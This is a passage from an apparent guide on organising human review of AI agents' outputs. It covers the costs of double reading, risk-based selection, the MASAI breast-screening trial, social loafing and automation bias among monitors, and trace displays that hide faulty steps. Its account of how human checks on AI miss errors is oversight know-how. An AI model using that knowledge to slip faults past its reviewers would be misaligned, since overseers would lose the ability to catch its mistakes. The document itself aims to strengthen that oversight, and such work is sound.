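Children in groups also reported less mental load, by about 0.7 points on a nine-point scale, but the less prepared among them did not reliably learn more. A team review may likewise feel easier without being better. The size of the effect is also uncertain because the children in each of the four conditions worked in a separate classroom, so a difference between rooms could look like an effect of collaboration.

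*Searching for Synergy in Shared Workspace Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) studies a setting closer to a shared interface. In its 1,482 sessions, adding collaborators could lower performance. The collaborators were simulated, so they did not get tired or lose time to discussion as people do. The result suggests that more participants do not always help, but it is not evidence about people's workload.

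### How far reviewing a trace resembles these tasks

Many laboratory tasks make people share information. In a mathematics exercise described in the 2018 paper, each group member received only some of the facts needed. Nederhand and colleagues did not allow notes, so people had to remember everything. Such rules give groups an advantage almost by design, since working together may be the only way to see the whole problem or remember all of it.

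Each Monday reviewer can see the whole trace, scroll back to step 3, search for "tax" and write down what the agent assumed. According to the theory, a second person helps by adding working memory. A notepad gives a lone reviewer some of the same relief without any coordination, so working in a group should help less with reviewing traces than it did in the experiments that favoured groups.

Checking a finished result can also be simpler than producing it. Finding the best room assignment requires weighing many students and rules together, but a reviewer can check whether two students who must live apart share a room by looking at one room. Reviewers can often divide an output into small checks like this, and a second person in the conversation has little to add on such tasks.

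Some faults are hard to find when reviewers split up the steps. An early assumption may be wrong in a way that shows only in the final figures, or something may be missing that no single step would reveal. Outside experiments, reviewers may also know different things. For example, one may understand the billing system and another the tax rules. These cases look much more like the ones in which a group should gain, according to the theory, and a conversation may be the only way to put the facts together.

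In an earlier experiment, Kirschner, Paas and Janssen (2011, *Differential effects of problem-solving demands*) found that people learned better in groups when they solved problems, but better alone when they studied worked examples. An agent's trace resembles a worked example because it sets out the steps and ends with an answer. A reviewer who only follows the steps to see whether they make sense is doing something like studying one, and probably works best alone. A reviewer who doubts the answer and tries to work out what the agent should have done is closer to solving a problem.

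That suggests reading alone and bringing in a colleague for the few outputs that turn out to be puzzling. The analogy is loose, because the experiment measured learning and a review team looks for faults. Still, the time it takes to work together suggests the same approach.

### Discussing everything or only disagreements

Suppose two reviewers each read all 200 Monday outputs, which takes 40 person-hours in total, and then spend two minutes discussing each one. The discussion takes up both reviewers' time, so it adds 200 × 2 × 2 = 800 person-minutes, or 13.3 person-hours, which is a third more than reading alone.

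The two reviewers could instead record their verdicts separately and discuss only the outputs on which they differ. If each finds 60% of the 20 faulty outputs and their misses are independent, they disagree on 2 × 0.6 × 0.4, or 48%, of them, which is 9.6 outputs. If each also wrongly flags 5% of the 180 sound outputs, again independently, they disagree on 2 × 0.05 × 0.95, or 9.5%, of those, which is 17.1 outputs. They would then have about 27 outputs to discuss, which at two minutes per output takes about 1.8 person-hours.

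| | Outputs they disagree on | Person-hours to discuss everything | Person-hours to discuss only disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pair, independent | 26.7 | 13.3 | 1.8 |
| Pair, errors correlated at 0.5 | 13.4 | 13.3 | 0.9 |
| Three people, independent | 40.1 | 20.0 | 4.0 |

When three people discuss every output, the discussion takes as much working time as having a fourth person read the whole list. The table's estimate favors the larger team because it assumes that three people can settle an output as quickly as two.

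The independent pair saves about 11.5 hours by not discussing the outputs on which it already agrees. Discussing them could uncover only the faults that both reviewers passed, 3.2 on average. A third person could use the same 11.5 hours to read about 115 of the outputs that both had passed, and would find about 1.3 of those faults, with around six more false alarms. To do as well, the pair would have to find about 40% of the faults they had both missed, in two-minute conversations about outputs that neither found suspicious. That seems optimistic, though no experiment on AI outputs has measured it.

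The 1.8 hours spent discussing disagreements are easier to justify. If one flag is enough to send an output back, discussion cannot add to the faults found, but it can remove false alarms. At half an hour to clear each false alarm, discussion makes up for the time it takes once it removes about four of the 17, provided that the reviewers do not also dismiss real faults.

A short list of disagreements can mean that both reviewers missed the same faults. When the pair's errors are correlated at 0.5, the discussion takes only 0.9 hours, but the number of faults that both reviewers missed rises from 3.2 to 5.6, and none of these faults appear on the list.

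## Choosing which outputs get a second reviewer

Giving every output a second reviewer doubles the reading, and AI tools are already giving people much more to read. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. Midway through, the company's chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to double the number of pull requests they opened. Pull requests are proposed code changes that colleagues can review before they join the main codebase. The average active developer opened 44.3 pull requests in April 2026, up from 21.2 a month in early 2025.

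The number of pull requests at the company grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the number of reviewers grew to 1.5 times. Each reviewer therefore handled about twice as many pull requests, and the median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61.

The share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that an AI reviewer checked rose from about 19% to 84%. By these figures, people reviewed about 2.4 times as many pull requests as before, but the number that no person reviewed grew about ninefold. Much of the extra human review was also cursory. The median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, but roughly doubled the number they approved without comment.

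The share of reverts, in which developers undo an earlier change, did not rise. The researchers take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, though reverts don't count faults that nobody has noticed yet. The data come from one company with unlimited AI budgets, so the growth in volume is probably near the top of the range across companies.

Public code projects show gaps in review too, but the cause is less clear. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), which covers 224 organisations, someone other than the author reviewed about 80% of pull requests without traceable AI use. The rate for those with AI was typically 8 points lower, but the gap disappeared when the analysis weighted by contributor, so it may have more to do with who uses AI heavily than with how reviewers treat AI code. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't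 the Reviews You're Looking For*, found no recorded review for 61% of agent-written pull requests in popular projects. (Some maintainers may have read them without leaving a comment.)

*On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that when people submitted code they had written with AI, those with little ownership of the codebase got faster approval and less scrutiny than core members, though one would expect them to know the code least. Teams that don't decide which outputs to review most closely may give their reviewers' time to outputs that need it less.

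### Reading the riskiest outputs twice

In the invented Monday example, one person has read all 200 outputs and found 12 of the 20 faults. A colleague of equal skill could read all 200, a random 50, or the 50 that seem most likely to be faulty. Suppose that last group contains 14 of the 20 faults, and that the two reviewers miss faults independently of each other.

| Second reading of | Hours | Extra faults found | Hours per extra fault |
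|---|---|---|---|
| All 200 outputs | 20 | 4.8 | 4.2 |
| A random 50 | 5 | 1.2 | 4.2 |
| The riskiest 50 | 5 | 3.4 | 1.5 |
| The other 150 | 15 | 1.4 | 10.4 |

A second reviewer who checks only the riskiest quarter of the outputs provides 70% of the benefit of checking them all, in a quarter of the time. Checking the other 150 takes 15 more hours and finds one or two more faults.

The formula for the price of each extra fault also shows which groups of outputs deserve a second reader. Let t be the hours needed to read one output, f the share of the group that is faulty and H the hours that a missed fault costs the firm. With p and r again as the detection rate and the correlation between misses, and leaving aside the time spent on false alarms, a second reading is worthwhile when

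f > t / [H·p(1 − p)(1 − r)]

If each review takes six minutes and detects 60% of faults, and the reviewers' misses are independent, a second review is worthwhile when the chance of a fault is above about 10%, assuming a missed fault wastes four hours. That threshold is 42% for a change to an internal report that someone could put right in an hour, so a second review is hardly ever worthwhile. It is 0.4% for a change that could delete customer records and waste 100 hours, so nearly every such output should have a second review. A correlation of 0.5 between the reviewers' misses doubles all three thresholds. The definition of "high-risk" must therefore include both the chance of a fault and the harm it would do.

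If one flag is enough to send an output back, the second reader can also skip whatever the first reader flagged. That leaves about 40 of the riskiest 50 outputs to read and saves an hour without missing any additional faults. The drawback is that the second reader then knows that a colleague has passed everything on the list.

### What breast screening shows

The best measurements of selective double reading come from breast screening. In many European programmes, two radiologists read every mammogram. The Swedish MASAI trial compared this with an AI-supported procedure by randomly assigning 105,934 women to one or the other (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025, *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*).

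In the AI-supported group, a commercial system first gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read each mammogram that scored 1 to 9, and two read each that scored 10, about 7% of the total. The radiologists could see the score while reading. The system also marked suspicious spots, but radiologists were told to turn these marks on only at the end of their own reading.

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) adds the final results after two years of follow-up. These include interval cancers, which are diagnosed between a screening that did not find them and the next scheduled one. The table's interval cancer counts come from Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

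| | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| False positives | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Detection rate | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

Radiologists with AI support found 29% more cancers than those without it, with 44% fewer readings and almost the same number of false positives. They needed about 181 readings per cancer found, compared with 419 without AI. The difference in interval cancers could easily be chance, since the result is compatible with anything from 35% fewer to 18% more. This narrowly met the trial's standard of ruling out a 20% increase.

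The workload figure counts readings, not minutes or mental effort, so it doesn't show whether a reading takes longer when there are scores and marks to consider. The AI-supported group had fewer second readers, but its radiologists also had risk scores and marks to help them, and the trial can't show how much each change contributed. The researchers hoped that the scores would bias the radiologists, making them more suspicious of high-risk images and less suspicious of low-risk ones. In signal detection terms, they wanted radiologists to use a different threshold for each risk level.

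The radiologists did not automatically follow the system. They were told to call back women in the riskiest 1% or so unless the finding was an obvious false alarm, and they called back only 39% of these women.

*Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* (2026) compares MASAI with two trials that used AI differently. In ScreenTrustCAD, an AI system replaced one of two radiologists, and the AI and the remaining radiologist found about as many cancers as two radiologists did (a ratio of 1.04). In AI-STREAM, a Korean study, a single radiologist found 13.8% more cancers with AI support than without it. The review calculates a pooled improvement of 13% but advises against using that figure because the three trials were designed to answer different questions.

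In all of these trials, AI helped people look for something in images the AI had not made, whereas reviewers of an agent's outputs are checking the AI's own work. The closest equivalent would be a separate AI checker that scores each output for risk before people read it. It is unknown whether such a checker could rank an agent's mistakes as well as the Swedish system ranked mammograms, and it may have the same blind spots as the agent. Screening programmes can also check their results against biopsies and years of follow-up, which few firms have for recent tasks.

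### Faults in the low-risk pile

A risk score may be best at picking out the faults that people would have found anyway. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* tested two versions of a commercial system on past mammograms. The newer version gave its highest score to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, up from 87.1% for the older one. Both versions gave that score to only about 45% of interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings. Some interval cancers grow fast and may not have been visible at screening, which may explain part of the gap, but the newer version did not narrow it.

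The same weakness would reduce the benefit in the Monday example. Suppose again that each reviewer catches 90% of the 10 plain faults and 30% of the 10 subtle ones. If the riskiest 50 outputs contain all the plain faults and four of the subtle ones, they still hold 14 faults. But the first reviewer catches nearly all the plain ones, so the second adds only 1.7 faults instead of 3.4, or one for every 2.9 hours of review. Choosing by risk is still the best use of the five hours.

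This is the main reason to give a second reader a random sample of the low-risk outputs too. Sampling is a poor way to find faults, but without it a team has little chance of finding out if its idea of risk is wrong. In the original example, the 150 low-risk outputs contain six faults, and about one in four random samples of 30 will contain none of them. One week without a fault is therefore weak evidence about the low-risk outputs, and the team needs to combine samples over time.

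### Calling a second person only when there is a conflict

A team can also bring in a second reviewer only when the first reviewer's unaided judgement differs from the AI's. Berger and colleagues tested this tie-breaking procedure on ten datasets, and it needed a second person in 22% to 49% of cases. It was more accurate on all ten than showing people the AI's advice, by 4.5 percentage points overall.

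When the AI was wrong, the procedure was about 12 points less accurate than people who had seen the AI's advice, and 17 points less accurate than people working without AI. If the first person makes the same mistake as the AI, nobody looks at the case again. The procedure was still more accurate overall because the AI was right 77% of the time. But a review team is there to catch the AI's errors, so the overall gain is the wrong measure of the procedure.

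Most reviewers of agents also see the output before they form a view. The agent has in effect already given its answer, so a conflict means that the reviewer flagged the output. On the Monday list, the second person would read the 21 flagged outputs in 2.1 hours. If that person's verdict is final, the team catches 7.2 faults and raises 0.5 false alarms, the same as if two people had read everything and both had to flag an output for it to count. This takes 22 hours instead of 40, so it is a quick way to clear false alarms. But the second person never sees the eight faults that the first one passed.

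To find those faults, the disagreement has to come from something other than the agent that did the work, such as a separate AI checker. If a checker has the same detection and false alarm rates as a person, and its misses are unrelated to the first reviewer's, it would flag about 13 of the outputs that the first reviewer passed, including 4.8 of the eight missed faults. A second person could read those 13 in 1.3 hours and confirm 2.9 of the faults, which is less than half an hour per confirmed fault. No other arrangement here takes nearly as little reviewer time per fault. This estimate is also the most optimistic, because it assumes that the misses of the checker and both reviewers are unrelated.

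Since few cases reach the second person, a team can afford to put its best reviewer there. Across five of the datasets, Berger and colleagues divided people into thirds by accuracy. When someone from the middle third judged first and someone from the top third broke ties, accuracy was 9.7 points higher than when the first person had AI advice. With a tiebreaker from the bottom third it was 3.3 points lower. (All these results come from recombining judgements that people had made separately, not from watching teams use the procedure.)

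### Checking the review instead of the output

A second person could also check the first person's review instead of writing another. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (Wang, Spinde and colleagues, 2026) compares the workload of such designs for scientific papers. Let F be the work of a full review and C the work of checking someone else's. Four independent reviews take 4F. If another person checks each one, the total is 4F + 4C. In the paper's mixed design, two people write full reviews that an AI system checks, and two more people check a single review that the AI wrote, for a total of 2F + 2C.

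Nobody timed either task, but if, for illustration, a review takes four hours and a check takes one, the three designs take 16, 20 and 10 hours. The mixed design needs less human work than four full reviews whenever a check takes less work than a review. A small pilot on one paper supports the assumption that checking takes less work. All four people who checked the AI's review said it was easier than ordinary reviewing, although two of them had not opened the paper. The calculation leaves out the work of the person who makes the final decision from all these reviews.

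Each design produces four judgements, but in the mixed design two of them depend on the same AI review and will tend to share its omissions. In the pilot, the four checkers rated the paper 5, 5, 5 and 6, while its original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. The checkers may have agreed more closely only because they had all read the same critique. On the Monday list, a colleague who reads only the first reviewer's notes might spot a bad reason for a flag, but cannot spot a fault that the notes don't mention.

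### One queue or separate lists

Once a team has decided which outputs need a reader, it can give each person a fixed list or let everyone draw from a common queue. When outputs arrive throughout the day, queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, can estimate the difference in waiting time. Suppose three reviewers are each busy 80% of the time, outputs arrive at random, and reviews take six minutes on average but vary widely. With separate lists, an output waits about 24 minutes before review starts. A common queue cuts the wait to about 6.5 minutes because nobody sits idle while a colleague has a backlog.

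If the reviewers are busy 95% of the time, the average waits rise to 114 and 36 minutes. Both arrangements use the same number of person-hours. These formulas treat reviewers as interchangeable and assume that they never hurry. Under pressure, reviewers may well shorten the queue by reading less carefully, and the rise in silent approvals at the company that He and colleagues studied looks a lot like this behavior.

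The common queue helps less on Monday morning, when all 200 outputs are already waiting. Three reviewers need about 6.7 hours each with or without it, and the queue only prevents one of them from finishing long before the others.

Fixed lists have advantages that the formulas leave out. The person who knows the billing system can get all the billing tasks, and everyone knows who is responsible for each task. In a common queue, people can leave the difficult outputs for someone else unless the tool assigns the next one. The tool also has to send each second reading to a different person. A reasonable compromise is to assign outputs by subject and let colleagues take over any that have waited too long.

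### Where the law requires two people

Article 14(5) of the EU AI Act makes a second reviewer mandatory in one case, remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in camera footage against a database. The organisation using the system may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The requirement does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law classes it as disproportionate. It takes effect on 2 December 2027, because the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law in force since July 2026, postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems.

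The two people check only the matches that the system reports, so the rule can catch false matches but not matches the system missed. The more independent the two checks are, the more false matches they catch. If each person would wrongly confirm 10% of false matches, both would confirm 1% of them if their errors are independent, and 5.5% if their errors have a correlation of 0.5. A recital to the Act suggests that it could be enough for the system to log the two verifications automatically. Such a log can show that two people confirmed the match even if the second had already seen the first one's answer.

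## Keeping each reviewer's effort up when responsibility is shared

Two people can confirm the same match even though only one of them has looked at it properly. Psychologists use the term social loafing for putting less effort into a task because others share responsibility for it. In classic experiments, people clapped more quietly and pulled less hard on a rope in a group than they did alone. Loafing also occurs in tasks closer to reviewing. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA on how people use automated aids, cites an experiment in which people watching a screen for brief flashes made more than twice as many errors in groups of three as they did alone.

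On the invented Monday list, the second reviewer has several reasons to read task 41 less carefully. If it is wrong, nobody will know which reviewer let it through. The colleague who ticked it is usually right, and if he has already found any errors, another careful reading changes nothing. *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024) reports that earlier research supports all of these reasons, since people loaf more when nobody can evaluate their contribution, when a co-worker performs well and when their work duplicates someone else's. Distance may also contribute. *Collaborating with Virtual Assistants in Organizations* describes a study of 140 people in 32 software-supported brainstorming teams, in which a diffused sense of responsibility helped explain why team size and dispersion affected loafing.

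People do not always loaf in teams, though. Torka, Mazei and Hüffmeier (2021), in *Together, everyone achieves more-or, less?*, pooled 622 comparisons of people's effort alone and in teams and found no overall difference. Whether people worked harder or less hard in teams depended on whether the team needed their contribution and whether they could compare themselves with colleagues. Hüffmeier, Hertel and colleagues argue that psychologists came to see loafing as nearly unavoidable partly because they relied on laboratory experiments. In the studies of real groups and imagined situations that Hüffmeier and colleagues review, people often worked harder in a group than alone.

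### How adding reviewers can lower detection

Cheng (2005), in *Redundancy and Reliability*, sets out a model in which loafing is a rational choice. Let e be the chance that an output is faulty, qᵢ the chance that reviewer i misses the fault, and B the penalty that every reviewer suffers if nobody catches it. Reading carefully enough to achieve a miss rate of qᵢ costs the reviewer an effort of c(qᵢ), which rises ever more steeply as the miss rate approaches zero. Each of the n reviewers picks the miss rate that minimises

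e·q₁·q₂·…·qₙ·B + c(qᵢ)

If the reviewers are all alike, they settle where a little more care would cost as much as it saves:

e·qⁿ⁻¹·B = −c′(q)

The left side is the saving, which depends on colleagues' miss rates. Adding a colleague reduces the saving, so everyone reads less carefully. Cheng proves that each reviewer's miss rate always rises with team size. The chance that the whole team misses a fault, qⁿ, can rise or fall as the team grows. It falls only if a 1% rise in a reviewer's miss rate lowers the cost of extra care, −c′(q), by more than 1%.

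The Monday figures illustrate this condition. Suppose each halving of the miss rate takes the same extra effort, which puts the model on the boundary. A reviewer who finds 60% of the faults alone will then find only about 37% in a pair, the break-even rate calculated earlier. Together, the pair will find 60%, the same as one reviewer working alone, and will spend no more effort in total. If perfection is harder to approach (with effort proportional to 1/q − 1), the pair finds about 71%, still well short of the 84% they would find if each worked as hard as a lone reviewer. If the effort curve is flatter than in the boundary case, the pair finds fewer faults than one person would.

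Cymek, Jahn and Manzey (2016), in *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation*, cite a simpler calculation by Sagan, in which each extra person makes everyone about 15% less reliable. Crews of two or three do better than one person, but larger crews do worse. If the 15% is read as percentage points, the Monday list shows the same pattern. One reviewer finds 12 of the 20 faults, two find 14, three find 13 and four find fewer than 10.

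Cheng's paper contains no data, and its reviewers are simpler than real ones. They are identical, their misses are independent, and they care only about their own effort and the shared penalty. They take no pride in the work, and no manager checks who reviewed which task. A firm can change this last condition if it finds out who missed what and holds each reviewer responsible for every fault they miss, even if a colleague catches it. The expected penalty then becomes e·qᵢ·F, where F is the personal penalty for a miss. This doesn't depend on colleagues' miss rates, so a larger team gives nobody a reason to reduce their effort.

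### Pairs monitoring the same automation

The best-known comparison of crews and individuals, *Automation bias and errors* (Skitka and colleagues, 2000), found no benefit from a second person. Pairs and people working alone were equally likely to miss problems that an automated aid had not announced and to follow its wrong instructions. Skitka's NASA report describes what appears to be the same experiment in more detail. 144 students flew simulated flights, 48 alone and 96 in pairs. The aid failed to announce six events, such as a gauge moving into the red, and gave six wrong instructions. The students knew that the aid could fail and that the gauges were always right. On average, they missed 1.85 of the six unannounced events and followed 3.25 of the six wrong instructions, and a second crew member made no significant difference to either figure.

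The experiment does not show that loafing was the cause, because nobody measured how closely each person watched the screen. The roles were also unequal, since only the pilot could press the buttons and the co-pilot had 75 multiplication problems to work through. To act on a problem, the co-pilot had to look up from the arithmetic, notice something wrong and get the pilot to respond.

Some of the students also learned about omission and commission errors beforehand. They followed an average of 2.59 wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 among students with ordinary training. Neither telling students that they must verify every instruction nor displaying the word "Verify" beside each one helped significantly. No form of training reduced the number of missed events. Explaining the bias therefore helps somewhat when the automation gives a wrong answer that people can check, but apparently not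 when it fails to report an event.

Cymek, Jahn and Manzey measured effort directly. Their 36 participants, nearly all students, did three tasks at once while running a simulated chemical plant. One task was to check 144 diagnoses made by an automated system, opening two readings for each. Some participants worked alone. Others believed that the person at the next workstation was checking the same diagnoses and that only the team's result would count.

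People working alone fully checked an average of 112 diagnoses, while people with a partner each checked 85, about a quarter fewer. Together, the two partners covered an average of 125 different diagnoses, which was not significantly more than one person working alone. Two people working independently, each checking as often as the lone participants, would have covered about 137. Over the 48 minutes, people with a partner came to check slightly less and people working alone slightly more. The experiment may have been too small to detect a modest advantage for pairs. Because the automation never failed, the results show how much people checked, not how many faults they would have found.

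*Redundant Automation Monitoring* (Cymek, 2018) included the automation failures that had been missing and also tested a remedy. In two experiments with a similar mix of tasks, people who shared the monitoring and expected only a team evaluation found 25% fewer failures than people working alone, and their pairs did no better than one person. Other participants also shared the monitoring but expected feedback on their own performance. They checked about as much as people working alone, and their pairs found more failures than individuals did. The feedback was due only after the experiment, so expecting it was enough to keep effort up.

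### Checking after a colleague

Reviewers often work one after another, and the second may or may not see the first one's marks. Cymek describes two experiments, run with Manzey and published in 2022, in which people checked the quality of chemicals while doing two other tasks. Neither person reduced their effort when the first person's ratings were hidden. But a second person who saw a highly reliable colleague's ratings checked much less and missed more defects. The first person's effort did not drop, and in both experiments the pairs still found more defects than people working alone.

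In the 2024 experiments, people no longer had other tasks to do. They searched 320 images made to resemble mammograms for a letter E among similar-looking Fs, using the mouse to sharpen one small area at a time. One image in ten contained a target. In the first experiment, with 60 people and hidden marks, lone searchers found 40% of the targets and pairs found 71%. Two people searching independently at that 40% rate would together find about 64%, so there was no sign of loafing. The pairs also raised 3.0 false alarms per session, compared with 1.6 for one person.

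People loafed in the control-room experiments but not in the image search, and the difference is hard to explain. In both settings people expected only a team evaluation, and in the 2016 control-room experiment, as in the image search, partners could not see each other's findings. Hiding verdicts therefore does not guarantee that people won't loaf. Having several tasks at once cannot be the full reason, because the people who checked chemicals with hidden ratings also had several tasks and did not loaf. Working at the same time as a partner, instead of before or after, may matter, but none of these experiments varied it separately.

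In the second experiment, 57 other people did the same search with visible marks. The marks supposedly came from a partner, but Cymek had scripted them. They showed every target correctly for the first three quarters of the session and none of the nine targets in the last quarter.

| | Alone | First of two | Second of two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds per image | 7.6 | 8.9 | 7.0 |
| Targets found in the last quarter (of 9) | 3.2 | 4.0 | 3.1 |
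| False alarms in the whole session | 1.6 | 3.8 | 0.4 |

The second inspectors spent significantly less time per image than the first inspectors, but not significantly less than people working alone. Part of the gap may exist because first inspectors tried harder, knowing a colleague would see their marks. The differences in targets found could easily be due to chance. Pairs found 67% of the targets in the last quarter, close to the 70% that pairs with hidden marks found in the same quarter. But Cymek put these pairs together afterwards from people who had never seen each other's real marks, so the experiment doesn't fully test what happens when a second reviewer reads a real colleague's verdicts.

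Hospitals face the same choice when two nurses check a dose of medicine. In an independent check, the second nurse calculates the dose from the prescription without knowing the first nurse's answer. In a primed check, the second nurse hears the answer and confirms it, which may involve no calculation. Cymek cites interview studies suggesting that double-checking can weaken each person's sense of responsibility, that staff neglect it when time is short, and that people tend to defer to authority. Interviews can reveal these habits, but they can't measure how many wrong doses either kind of check would catch. In breast screening, where detection has been measured, a Dutch study that Cymek also cites found that hiding the first radiologist's verdict from the second slightly increased both detection and false alarms.

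A partner's mistakes can keep people alert. In a 1997 document-checking experiment, second readers spent less time and missed more errors when the first reader had been highly reliable, but not when the first reader had been less reliable. Some experiments have found social compensation, in which people work harder to make up for a weak partner. In a simulated search for cracks in copper parts, the first inspectors had found only 66% of the flaws. Telling second inspectors that their colleague was highly experienced did not change how many flaws they found, probably because they could see what the colleague had missed. The risk of loafing is greatest when people check after a colleague who is nearly always right, as a good AI agent is too.

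### Looking without seeing

Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023), in *Lean back or lean in?*, asked 42 students to find scratches, cracks and soldering faults in 320 images of circuit boards. Some worked alone. The others worked after a robot arm had supposedly inspected the boards and marked the defects in red. They had watched the arm scanning boards before the session. The marks showed every defect for the first three quarters of the session, then left out five.

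People working after the robot found an average of 3.3 of the five defects, compared with 4.2 for people working alone. Both groups spent about the same time per image and uncovered roughly 90% of each board. They also rated their own effort similarly and said they felt responsible for the task. The researchers suspect that people working with the robot kept moving the mouse over the boards but took in less of what they saw.

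The difference is less certain than the reported probability of 2.9% suggests, because that figure appears to come from a one-sided test. On a conventional two-sided test, the probability is about 7%. Loafing is also not the only possible cause. For three quarters of the session, people in the robot group had no defects of their own to find, while the others were finding them regularly. People often overlook things that rarely turn up, with or without a partner. Either problem could affect someone reviewing a reliable agent. Personal feedback should help if the cause is loafing, and adding some known faults to the list should help if the cause is rarity.

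The session lasted only about 90 minutes. *Do humans get lazier when robots help with tasks?* (Brewer Gillham, 2023) quotes Onnasch as saying that motivation tends to drop much more in longer, routine shifts with little monitoring or feedback. The experiment did not test that claim, and the researchers want to repeat the study with skilled workers in real workplaces. Nearly all the experiments described here used students or other volunteers new to the task. They worked for an hour or two with simple automation whose errors they could catch by checking a gauge or an image, and none had to follow an agent's forty-step trace.

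### How loafing appears in the logs

A shared tool can record how long each person had an output open and which parts of the trace they looked at. In the 2016 control-room experiment, loafing showed clearly in the number of readings people opened. For an agent's work, the equivalent is whether the reviewer opened the evidence behind the result, such as the query that produced a figure, or read only the summary. Short reading times are a weaker sign of loafing, since skilled people are often quick. A fairer test compares a reviewer's times on shared outputs with their own times on similar outputs that nobody else will read.

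Near-total agreement with the first reviewer is also suspicious, but the overall agreement rate is a poor way to detect low effort. On the Monday list, the first reviewer flags 21 outputs and passes 179. A colleague who passed every output without opening any would agree with her on 89.5% of them, while an equally skilled colleague who read them all independently would agree on only about 87%.

The flags are more informative:

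| Second reviewer | First reviewer's 21 flags confirmed | New flags added |
|---|---|---|
| Reads independently | 8 | 13 |
| Reads carefully, errors correlated at 0.5 | 14 | 7 |
| Copies the first reviewer | 21 | 0 |
| Passes everything unread | 0 | 0 |

A second reviewer who almost never adds a flag over several weeks has probably stopped looking, unless the first reviewer is exceptionally good. This is inferred from the invented rates and was not tested in any of the experiments.

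Reviewers can leave normal-looking logs without paying attention, as the circuit-board experiment suggests. Asking them how hard they worked is no more reliable, since Torka and colleagues found that people whose effort rose in a team reported the increase, but people whose effort fell did not report the drop. The most direct measure of effort is how many known faults each reviewer finds. Airports use a similar method, with software that inserts fake threats into X-ray images of bags.

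### What to change in the procedure

Individual feedback has the most direct experimental support, though it was tested on people monitoring automation in a laboratory. For a review team, it would mean regularly telling each reviewer how many known faults they caught and how many sound outputs they wrongly flagged. Twenty faults a week are too few to judge a reviewer on one week's results, because someone whose true detection rate is 60% will score below 50% or above 70% in about a quarter of weeks by chance. The team should therefore combine the results over a month or more.

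Researchers have also tested hiding the first reviewer's verdict, with mixed results. Second reviewers put in less effort when they could see a reliable colleague's ratings of chemicals and had other work to do, but not when the ratings were hidden. For pairs whose only task was searching images, hiding the marks made little difference to the number of targets found. Hiding the first verdict probably matters most for reviewers who fit their checks in between meetings and other tasks. Setting aside time only for reviewing might also help, but that is an inference from separate experiments that differed in other ways.

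The idea that putting a reviewer's name on each output helps is inferred from research on loafing, and the name alone may achieve little. Mosier, Skitka and Heers made some pilots of highly computerised aircraft accountable for their performance in flight scenarios, and this had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable double-checked the automation more and made fewer errors, but careful pilots may be more likely to feel accountable. A name is more likely to work if the reviewer expects to hear later whether the output was sound. The team can also give each reviewer something that only they will check, such as the tax rules or the database queries, so that everyone's work is needed, but those parts then have only one reader.

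None of these experiments tested rotating reviewers, but it might help. In the visible-mark experiment, the first inspectors searched for longer than the second, so a person who always goes second may get used to looking quickly. Taking turns at going first spreads that risk but doesn't remove it. Changing partners weekly might also stop a reviewer from trusting one reliable colleague too much.

The order of reading is easier to change. In the hidden-mark experiment, people spent 8.8 seconds per image in the first quarter of the session and 6.9 seconds in the last. Practice may explain some of that drop, but two reviewers who both start at output 1 will both be at their most hurried when they reach output 200. If one of them starts from the bottom of the list, at least one reviewer will reach each output in the first half of their work.

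## Setting up the shared screen

Many of these safeguards depend on settings in the shared tool, such as whether reviewers see a colleague's tick before or after they decide. Someone has to choose those settings before the review starts, beginning with what reviewers see when they open an output.

### What part of the trace to show

A full trace is usually too long to read. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026, Data & Society) cites a case in which five cooperating agents exchanged 90 messages, totaling 7,230 words, to answer a question about the birthplaces of US presidents. Reading them at 240 words a minute would take about half an hour, five times as long as the reviewers in the invented Monday example spend on an output.

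A summary is quicker to read but can leave out the step that went wrong. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues examined this problem in three studies of a web-browsing agent, each with 12 employees of a large technology firm who worked alone. (Eight people took part in both of the first two.)

The first study used the agent's ordinary display, a list of every step with summaries and screenshots. One task was to work out what a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 answers were wrong. In six cases the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Only three people noticed, and none of them reached the right answer. Participants found the list long and repetitive, and many looked mainly at the final answer.

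In the second study, people judged finished answers using three shorter displays that the researchers had made by hand.

| Display | What it shows | Wrong answers judged correctly | Average time per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | The agent's main actions in order | 9 of 23 | 6.5 minutes |
| Citation | A short justification linked to screenshots | 12 of 23 | 6.5 minutes |
| Specification | The task's requirements and the agent's assumptions | 15 of 23 | 8.7 minutes |

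Each display came with different tasks, so task difficulty may explain some of the difference. But people's reasons for accepting wrong answers fit the pattern. They often wrote that the agent's process had seemed reasonable, and one explained, "I think I could follow a similar process as it did."

A sensible plan can contain a badly executed step. Suppose an agent has to calculate a profit margin. It plans to look up the prices, convert the currency and do the division, but it looks up last year's prices. A flowchart shows "looked up prices", as it would if a careful person had done the work, so the reviewer approves the plan and treats that as approval of the answer.

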